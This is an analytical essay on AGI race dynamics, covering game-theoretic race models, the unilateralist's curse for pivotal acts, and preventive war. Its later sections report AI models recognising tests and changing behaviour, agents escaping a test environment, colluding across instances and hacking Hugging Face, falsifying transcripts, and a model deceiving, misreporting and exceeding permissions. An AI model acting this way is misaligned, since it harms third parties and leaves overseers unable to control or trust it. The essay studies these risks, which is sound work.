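Both developers can think this way at once. If each rates itself at 0.80 and the other at 0.70, each has a threshold of −12.5, and at least one of them is wrong. This can happen without unusual arrogance, because a developer knows its own safety work in detail but sees only what its rival publishes, so it could easily underrate the rival.

The premium also answers the objection about well-meaning developers, because it gives even them a reason to race. Suppose two developers would share the benefits of AGI equally, so that neither cares who wins. If each still believes that it has a 0.80 chance of building a safe AGI and its rival only a 0.70 chance, then by its own estimate, going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 20 for an investment of 10. Each would therefore choose to deploy first even if the AGI had no other value, although neither wants power over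 the other.

Hurrying can also destroy the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. In Tan's model, safety π increases with research time τ according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If four years of safety research would make an AGI 80 per cent likely to be safe, three years at the same speed of learning would make it only 70 per cent likely. A developer that deployed a year early to beat a rival it rated at 70 per cent would then be as dangerous as that rival. Tan's thresholds don't include this loss of safety because Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, with the safety of each AGI already fixed.

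Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that humanity survives, would slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. It might even speed up the race. If an accident convinced the developer that a catastrophe would cost 400 instead of 200, and it still rated its rival at 0.78, its threshold would fall from 7.5 to 2.5. But this assumes the accident doesn't reduce the developer's confidence in itself. An accident with its own AI, or with one built by the same methods, might lower π_self too. If π_self fell to the level of π_rival, the premium would disappear.

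Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk and Altman, who have all defended going fast, as evidence that AI leaders reason this way. Altman is a poor example, because Tan attributes to him the argument that AGI led by a democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. That argument is about who should hold power, so it is closer to enmity than to a belief in safer methods. Tan also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AGI, in May 2024, but commercial pressure could explain that just as well.

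### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. An agreement to hold back won't last without enforcement, because each side gains by cheating even if it is certain the other will comply. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable, and the problem is to give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back.

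According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), either game is possible. In the paper's model, two countries each choose steady or accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one will get there first. The winner receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If one accelerates while the other stays steady, the steady country's chance of being first drops from one half to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the extra danger of catastrophe.

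Suppose that the rival is steady. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, steady development by both is stable and the game is a trust dilemma. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 16, and one country's payoffs look like this:

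| Choices | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, rival steady | 66 | 46 |
| It is steady, rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country gains by accelerating against a steady rival when the shared cost is 10, but loses when it is 30. If the rival accelerates, the country gains 16 by accelerating too. That gain is the same in both cases because the country bears the shared cost whatever it does. Tan found the same cancellation. In both models, a country should race against a rival that races. The models differ in whether the rival's racing is fixed or a choice that could change.

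Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The longer AGI is likely to take, the more the income earned in the meantime matters. Suppose the countries face the prisoner's dilemma above, with a shared cost of 10, and each sticks to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as steady development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating against a steady rival. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. But a country seems unlikely to earn more by going slower than its rival, given how much money AI companies make from having the best model.

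Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can punish each other. They might agree to develop steadily, and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. If AGI is far enough away, this works whenever both countries earn more by developing steadily than by both accelerating. That is plausible, because a race makes both spend heavily just to stay level. But each country must notice when the other speeds up, and the threat deters less as AGI gets close, because there is less future income to lose.

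Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and point out that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control. It would also have to improve so fast that rivals could not catch up, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, whoever controlled it could dominate their fellow citizens, and a democracy might not survive that. A rival power might also attack before the project was finished. If governments understand all this, each should prefer that nobody builds a superintelligence.

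Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The table in the paper fits their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If that were −50 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. They themselves write that, on the realist view of states they adopt, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst-case outcome. A payoff of 0 therefore seems too mild when mutual racing is worth 1.

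They also give an example in which self-confidence leads to a race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident that it can control the system. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than an uncontrolled AI, so it builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk to human survival to avoid a 20 per cent risk of Chinese dominance. It would hold back if it were only 75 per cent confident in its own control, or if it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent. The example is compatible with a trust dilemma, since the United States builds only because it doubts China's restraint.

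*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from 2026, gives a simpler calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone gets −D if it causes doom, which has probability p, and V otherwise. Building alone is therefore worse than restraint when p is above V/(V + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 per cent makes the game a trust dilemma, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

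This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer can't lose a race if its rival is holding back. Tan's model includes that fear of losing, but the size of the catastrophe cancels out. The same numbers can therefore lead to opposite conclusions in the two models. With a prize of 40 and a catastrophe of 200, the crossover risk is about 17 per cent. The AGI in the earlier example carries a higher risk, 20 per cent, so mutual restraint would be stable between two developers who trusted each other. In Tan's model, the same two developers both try to deploy first.

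### Pausing while a rival races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, go further and find conditions under which a state should pause even if its rival races. They give a safe win a value of 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe against it. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a racing state that builds superintelligence first has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk but can still win.

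In one example, two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use). By their formulas, each state should race whatever the other does if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, the states face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does.

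In this model the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the rival races, because a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and its superintelligence would be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, and if the catastrophe is terrible enough, this is worth more than a better chance of winning. Tan's follower has no chance of winning and so can't reduce the risk by waiting. However, it seems generous to assume that a state can stop for safety and still come first almost one time in five, with a superintelligence that is certain to be safe.

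A large lead changes the outcome again. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race, because cutting corners is its only real hope of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". It is a bad result for a careful leader, because its caution gives a less careful rival a chance to win.

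A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier. With two equal states, if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value, the point at which mutual pausing becomes stable falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has nearly the same effect. A developer known to be planning a pivotal act makes restraint harder, because its rivals would expect to keep little if it won.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do with a rival close behind. Anthropic also gave governments' growing interest in competitiveness as one reason for loosening its own policy.

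### What happens if a developer holds back?

These models differ mainly in what a developer can expect if it holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys and the developer becomes a follower, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's, the rival may hold back too, and then nobody has a superintelligence. Tan explains the difference from Abraham and colleagues similarly, saying that they describe a choice countries make before the race begins, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

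Both views can be put on one scale. In the example with an AGI worth 40, deploying is worth −18 to the developer. If the developer and its rival are equally safe, holding back is worth −40q, where q is the probability that the rival then deploys, so the developer should deploy when q is above 45 per cent. If the developer rates the rival's safety at 0.70 instead of 0.80, holding back is worth −60q, and the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival should therefore deploy at a lower probability that the rival will.

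Tan assumes in effect that q is 1. This is too strong as a general rule, because a rival that is racing today might still stop before deployment if it thought others would. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay when no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. But companies and governments have given each other little reason to believe that q is low. Tan agrees that a leader can be careful if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is years from deployment. When both are close to deployment, monitoring may have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe AGI in desperation.

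Tan also assumes that the first AGI settles the matter. Suppose instead that neither AGI can stop the other, and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If the rival deploys, the developer raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 36 per cent by deploying too. Because the developer shares this added risk, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. If it would get half of the prize, it should deploy only if the AGI is worth more than about 131, instead of 12.5.

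*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent all others. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that if a misaligned AI built by a developer who lost the race could still cause doom, mutual pausing might be the only stable outcome when the risk is high. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

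This matters for pivotal acts because a pivotal act would let the first AGI end the race. Once a race is on, that prospect lowers the total risk, since only one AGI gets the chance to go wrong. But it also removes a reason to stay out of the race, because a developer that believes itself as safe as its rival can tell itself that joining adds no danger.

A country that trusts its own safety methods more than its rival's can have reason to abandon an agreement that the rival is keeping. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks alike, and leave differing perceptions to later work. In their trust dilemma with a shared cost of 30, accelerating adds three percentage points of risk if a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. Suppose one country believes that its rival's AGI would be more dangerous than its own even at a steady pace. If it thinks the difference is more than seven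 percentage points, it should accelerate, even though the rival is doing what it promised. Inspections confirming the rival's steady pace wouldn't solve this, because the country objects to the rival's safety methods, not its speed.

A complete halt doesn't have this weakness. If a developer is sure its rival will build nothing, it has to compare the risk of its own AGI with having no AGI at all, so its opinion of the rival's safety methods makes no difference.

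## How far should a developer trust its own judgement that its AI is safe?

Tan's saviour premium and any decision to perform a pivotal act both depend on a developer's estimate of its own safety. When several developers can each act alone, the one that acts is likely to be the one that has overestimated its safety the most, even if developers are careful, well-meaning and usually right about how safe they are.

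### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group whose members can each do something that would affect everyone, such as releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the Earth. They all want the common good, but nobody knows the true value of the action. Each member estimates it, with some random error, and acts only if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see this and hold back, but a single mistaken member is enough for it to happen.

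Suppose that five developers could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a disaster, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it would be 88 per cent. The developers needn't all be ready at the same time, because if the leader builds an AGI and holds back, the next developer faces the same choice when it catches up.

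In the general model, the action has a true value V, and F is the cumulative distribution of members' errors in estimating V. If V is negative, one member wrongly judges it positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N members does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single member misjudges the action 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time. If V is −3, the chance that at least one of five misjudges it falls below 1 per cent, but it returns to 58 per cent if the standard deviation is also three times as large. The curse therefore matters most when the typical error is about as large as the harm.

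Good intentions don't prevent the curse, which arises in the model even though nobody is selfish or biased. The members' average estimate may be very accurate, but the highest estimate decides what happens. Similarly, auction winners often overpay because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Tan links the curse to the saviour premium, but unlike the premium, the curse can arise even if no developer thinks itself safer than the others.

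### Sharing, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do it. One is for the members to share their data and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But this takes time, people often still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is dangerous. For example, an AGI developer that explained in detail why its system was safe might also reveal how to build one.

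Members can also discount their own estimates by each asking what the action would be worth if everyone else thought it was a bad idea, since its own decision matters only in that case. If a developer starts out thinking a pivotal act is as likely to be good as bad, and its judgement is right 90 per cent of the time, it should be 90 per cent confident after judging the act good. If it then learns that four equally reliable developers have independently judged the act bad, its confidence should fall to about 0.1 per cent.

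Or they can keep their opinions and let the group decide. If the five developers hold a majority vote, at least three must be wrong for the harmful act to go ahead, and the chance of that is 0.9 per cent. Even letting the tallest member decide would reduce the chance from 41 to 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule, but it works because it leaves only one person who can make the mistake. In a more practical example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at Asilomar the following February.

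A vote among only those able to perform the action would leave out people who lack the means only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed them. This would seriously bias a vote on a pivotal act, since developers who oppose such acts wouldn't prepare for one. The vote would also exclude most of the people whose lives depended on the result.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite error. If a pivotal act would save the world but needs the agreement of five developers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41 per cent chance that they will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. It can affect multilateral strategies, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

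The model also assumes that an action has the same value whoever performs it. This isn't true of pivotal acts, because each developer would use a different AI. A developer might reasonably conclude that the others are holding back because their AIs are unsafe, while its own is safe. But an overconfident developer would find this reasoning just as convincing, and would then ignore the others' restraint, which is the best evidence that it was wrong.

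### When the group is wrong

The calculation for five developers assumes that their errors are independent, but they may well use the same tests and read the same papers. Suppose that half the time all five rely on one shared verdict, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that the harmful act goes ahead is then as follows:

| Developers' errors | Any one can act | Majority must agree | All must agree |
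|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five developers who would all make the same mistake are no more likely to make it than one. But shared errors also make voting much less useful. Developers may share errors in AI testing because they now use AI models to evaluate other models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's safety assessments, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might only reflect shared assumptions.

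This also helps the lone dissenter. A reader of the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that if nine in ten people take their opinion from the same guru, their majority is weak evidence. If the four developers who objected in the example above had all relied on a single test, they should count as one objector, and the fifth developer's confidence should fall from 90 to 50 per cent instead of to 0.1 per cent.

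The essay argues that people who defied the majority have mostly done good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who made colleagues disinfect their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It says that society already punishes dissent in many ways, and that a general rule against acting alone would only add to the pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissent may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suspect that we remember successful dissenters better than failed ones.

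None of these cases is much like a pivotal act. Semmelweis could compare death rates and stop if he was wrong. Petrov's decision made a war less likely to start, and Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to others to act. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, is a closer parallel. He realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat was conscientious, but he later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

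Armstrong (2016) sensibly argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse does little harm when institutions correct individual overconfidence. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks caution matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. A pivotal act would also have no later stage at which someone else could catch a mistake.

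### What would be safe enough for a pivotal act?

A developer that thought other projects had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone might reasonably use an AI with a 10 per cent chance of doing so. But it would need to be able to tell an AI with a 10 per cent risk from one with a 60 per cent risk.

If an ordinary AI product performs a task 300 times without a failure, its developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts, provided the trials resemble the real task. But a developer can't rehearse disabling every other AGI project in the world even once, at least not against opponents who are really trying to stop it. It would help to have the AI design a device that human engineers test separately, but the developer still wouldn't know how the AI would behave once it had the power to use the device on everyone.

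Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the AI can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned. If its tests catch nine in ten misaligned AIs and never fail an aligned one, a pass should lower that figure to 2.4 per cent. If most misaligned AIs recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only one in ten, the developer would see the same pass, but it should lower the figure only to 18 per cent.

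A developer usually gets a second chance if an AI misbehaves. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, considers a developer that switches off all its AI systems as soon as it sees one seriously attempt to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer notices one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 50 per cent chance of alerting the developer, the risk is about 2 per cent. But a pivotal act requires giving an AI the means to defeat the rest of the industry. A misaligned AI with those means might well succeed at its first attempt, and the developer couldn't learn from its mistake.

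A developer can misjudge whether its AI is safe without being reckless. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people might deploy a misaligned AI while believing misalignment was unlikely, for example because the AI had deceived them during testing. They might also suspect a problem but expect it to be small or think they could contain it.

### What developers know about their models

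Some of the conditions for this mistake already exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Part of their evidence is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. These are only the cases that developers can see, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of the reasoning that matters, according to the critique of Claude Opus 4.8's assessment.

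A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected the results. A model may attack more readily if it thinks the victim isn't real, for example. So the figures could be too high or too low as a guide to its behaviour outside the test. GPT-5.5's good results were also a poor guide to how its successors would behave.

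OpenAI learned in July 2026 how little it knew about some of its own systems. During internal cybersecurity tests, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

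OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) frankly describes what the company missed. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. This led to a breakdown in early July, but the managers who dealt with it didn't understand what this meant, so OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests. The agents attacked Hugging Face a few days later. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay at a week, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

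OpenAI had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. The company says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, though a problem is easier to find when one already knows what to look for. The records weren't wholly reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

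The developer had misunderstood its agents, though they didn't want to take over the world. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some agents refused to take part. The attackers wrongly believed that a right answer would count only if they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

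The difficulty of the tasks was an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some were impossible because the test's writers had made mistakes. Agents tried more and more extreme methods instead of giving up. An AI that had to stop every other AGI project would be in a similar position, since nobody knows whether it could do this within all the limits its makers had set.

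This is still imperfect evidence about a pivotal act, because OpenAI was testing a research model with reduced safeguards and hadn't declared it safe for anything so ambitious. The company later found that the normal ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. So a model's behaviour can change greatly with its surroundings, and the surroundings of a pivotal act would be new.

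*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced parts of the incident, finds a more general gap in developers' tests, which usually check whether one agent does one particular bad thing in one run. At Hugging Face, thousands of runs combined several kinds of misbehaviour, some of them fairly minor. A developer could therefore test each kind separately, find nothing alarming, and still not know what many copies of its AI would do together.

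### Failures found in time

Developers catch some failures before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI acted on these results despite a commercial reason to ignore them, so it would be unfair to assume that developers always interpret test results in their own favour.

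But noticing a fault is easier than understanding it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still had to find the root cause, and it planned to keep using the same base model. OpenAI had also written that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A company can delay a chatbot until it understands the fault, but a developer that expected a rival to build AGI first would find it harder to wait. It would also have no reason to delay over faults that its tests had missed.

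Anthropic is more confident about its current models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". It finds no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5, which is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparing a new model with its predecessors is a reasonable way to assess it when it resembles them. The critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment claims only that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

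These assurances are about present models, and some of the reasons for them wouldn't apply to an AGI that could perform a pivotal act. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't undermine its own safety assessment, partly because it wasn't very reliable at complex tasks. Anthropic also relied on its experience with earlier models. An AI that could disable the world's other AGI projects would have to be extremely reliable at complex tasks, and no earlier model would have done anything comparable.

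### Why a rival couldn't check

Suppose a developer's AGI really is safe and the developer honestly says so. A rival would still have to take this largely on trust. It can't verify an AI's intentions the way it might count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that even measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Test results wouldn't settle the matter, because the rival wouldn't know how many misaligned AIs would have passed the same tests or which results the developer had left out.

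METR's investigation gives some idea of what checking would involve. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI cooperated, inviting them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence, and the events they were investigating mostly took place within a single week. Even so, they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

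METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. A rival government wouldn't necessarily accept such a compromise. It might want its own experts to run the AGI for a long time without restrictions, which would give it access to the technology the developer was trying to keep from it. METR thinks outside researchers would need deep access for weeks or months to fully investigate an incident's causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

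Current law would give outsiders little help in checking a developer's judgement that its AI is safe. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research. A developer preparing a pivotal act wouldn't need to put its AGI on the market, so the duty might never apply to it.

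An inspection would also go out of date, because the developer could retrain the AGI or give it new instructions the next day. The rival would therefore need continuing access, which outside evaluators might provide if both sides agreed. And if the developer proved that its AGI was under control, it would also have proved that the AGI obeyed the developer, which a foreign state might fear more than an AGI that obeyed nobody.

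## Would a rival state strike first?

Even a foreign government convinced that a developer's AGI was safe would have a reason to stop it, because an AI able to shut down other people's projects by force could probably also disable an army or a power grid. The government would prefer an obedient AGI to one that killed everyone, but it could lose control of its country's future in either case.

### Why a promise isn't enough

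The developer could sincerely promise to use its AGI only against other AGI projects, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state can't make a binding promise not to use power it will have later.

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so if both know roughly how a war would end, they should be able to agree on a division that leaves each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that they may fight anyway, either because each has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to bluff, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain once power has shifted. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explained war mainly by large, rapid shifts of power.

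Suppose a state and its rival share a benefit worth 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. The state has an even chance of winning a war today, but no chance tomorrow, when the rival will have AGI. If it attacks now, it can expect 5 − c, where 5 is half the total benefit and c is its losses from the war. If it waits, it gets at most 1, because even if the rival hands over all of today's benefit, it will take everything afterwards. The state therefore attacks if c is less than 4.

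If a war would cost each side 2, both could expect 3 from fighting. If the rival instead handed over 0.4 in every period, the state would get 4 and the rival would keep 6, so both should want the deal. But from the second period on, the rival could keep everything and the state could not stop it. A state that foresees this attacks, even though it would accept the terms if it could rely on the rival to keep them.

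Whether the state attacks depends on how far its chance of winning would fall. Suppose instead that it falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. A war fought tomorrow over the remaining nine periods would then be worth 2.05 to the state, so the rival would have a reason to keep offering at least that much. With today's benefit added, waiting could be worth 3.05, slightly more than attacking. If the chance fell to 40 per cent, waiting would be worth only 2.6 on the same terms, and the state would attack. So governments may be able to bargain their way through a slow change in AI capabilities, but not through a very sudden one, such as a pivotal act.

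Nuclear weapons can still deter the attack, because a nuclear war would do so much damage. If the damage to the state would be 100, a strike with a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war has an expected damage of 5. That is above the state's limit of 4, so it holds back, but with a 3 per cent chance it attacks. It would accept more risk if it thought being dominated was worse than losing its share. If domination did it a further 20 in damage, whether it came through waiting or through defeat in war, the state would attack whenever the expected damage from nuclear war was below 14. It would then accept up to a 14 per cent chance of nuclear war.

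A rival state would accept less risk if it doubted that AGI would do what people claim. Suppose it sees a one in four chance that the other side's AGI brings dominance, and otherwise expects the two sides to go on sharing equally. Waiting is then worth 4, and the state attacks only if its losses from war would be less than 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but the example shows that a rival's decision depends on its beliefs about AGI as much as on AGI itself.

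### Fear on both sides

The state in this example makes a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive strike is meant to stop a move the attacker believes is imminent, and it can happen even if neither side would gain from a war.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how fear could lead either side to strike first. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking this, so either might fire in what he regards as self-defence. Schelling called the same situation between states the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

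Suppose each side values peace at 10, moving first at 6, both moving at once at 3, and being caught unprepared at 0. Each side then prefers to wait if it thinks the chance that the other will move is below 57 per cent. If moving first is worth 9 instead of 6, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. Less suspicion is therefore enough to start a war that neither side wants when surprise brings a bigger advantage.

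With AGI, the two sides would have different first moves. The rival could attack the data centres, and the developer could use its AGI before anyone was sure that it was safe. A developer that feared missiles would sensibly spread out its computers, hide them and work faster, but to the rival this would look very much like preparing to use the AGI. A trained AI is a file that people can copy, so destroying one building after training is finished may achieve little. A government that means to attack therefore has a reason to do so early, even though that is when it knows least.

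In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But in the same collection, Miles Brundage in effect argues that speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

Kreps has a point about miscalculation. As Rendall and colleagues observe, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so two states could both go to war expecting to win. But openness solves only one of Fearon's two problems. In the ten-period example, the state has full information, as does its rival, and attacks because that information is alarming.

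### What Stalin did

At least one state has watched a hostile rival acquire a revolutionary weapon. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union raced to build its own instead of attacking. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, to build one as fast as possible. Soviet spies had already obtained a good deal of information from inside the Manhattan Project. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

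In the hurry, many of the early workers at Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, received very large doses of radiation, and the managers dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which people downstream used for water. Stalin's government often treated people this way, so the race can't explain all of it. But the race argument does predict that a frightened follower would act this way.

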